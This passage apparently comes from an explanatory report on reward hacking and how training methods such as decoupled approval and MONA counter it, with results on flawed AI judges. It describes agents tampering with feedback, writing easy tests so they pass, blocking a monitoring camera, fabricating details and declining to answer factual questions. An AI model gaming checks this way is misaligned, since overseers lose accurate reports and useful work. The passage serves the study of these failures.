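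Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, changed the training method instead. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out. It then draws a second action $b$ independently, and the rater says how good $b$ would have been. Suppose that carrying out $a$ corrupts the feedback by adding $T(a)$ to whatever the rater says. The average update is

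$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(b)+T(a))\,\nabla \ln \pi(b)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(b)\big] + \mathbb{E}[T(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(b)\big]$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore inflates the ratings of all actions equally and gives the agent no reason to tamper again. Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where the feedback passed through blocks that the agent could push. Agents trained by standard methods learned to interfere with the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the task.

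The cancellation fails if the agent can corrupt the feedback selectively, for example by persuading the rater that persuasion is good. It also doesn't change $A(b)$, so if $b$ is a false report of success that the rater would believe, it still gets 0.9. Decoupled approval addresses Wentworth's fourth step, in which the system takes control of the ratings, but not the everyday mistakes that he thinks lead to that step. The drawback is that raters must judge actions whose results they haven't seen.

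Farquhar and colleagues (2025) made a similar trade in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to take an early step only because it helps deceive the grader at the end. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be. Suppose the software agent writes its own tests before it repairs the program. Easy tests lead to a final score of 0.95 and thorough ones to 0.6, but the overseer rates the easy tests 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.8. Ordinary training would teach the agent to write easy tests, while MONA would teach it to write thorough ones.

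One of their experiments closely resembled this, and the ordinary agent did learn to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with a box and then push more boxes into the hole. Agents trained with MONA avoided both tricks. They earned less measured reward than the ordinary agents, who got part of theirs from the tricks, but they did better by the standard the researchers cared about.

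MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good plans that look pointless to the overseer. If an unusual first step would lead to a score of 1 but the overseer rates it 0.3, MONA trains the model away from it, whereas a model in ordinary training could discover the step's value by trial and error. Companies that compete on performance may not accept that loss. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as a false report at the end of a job.

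### AI models as judges

Most of these methods need more careful judgement than people have time to give, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. Wang and colleagues show what can happen when the judge doesn't check facts. They trained policies against two reward models with this flaw. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it made up details in 97–100% of their answers to questions about things that don't exist. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead.

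A second AI judge isn't automatically an independent check. When Wang and colleagues scored each answer by the lower of two reward models' scores, separate judges preferred the trained model to the starting model 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% when training used one reward model and no audits. Reward models also gave slightly higher scores to answers from their own model family, but this didn't make them easier to exploit. A judge's ability to verify answers mattered more than its relation to the model it was judging. An AI judge that can run a program or look up a source may therefore supply real information about goodness when one that only reads the answer can't.

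Some outputs, such as proposals for making AI safe, contain little that a judge can run or look up. People will also find these proposals among the hardest to check themselves.
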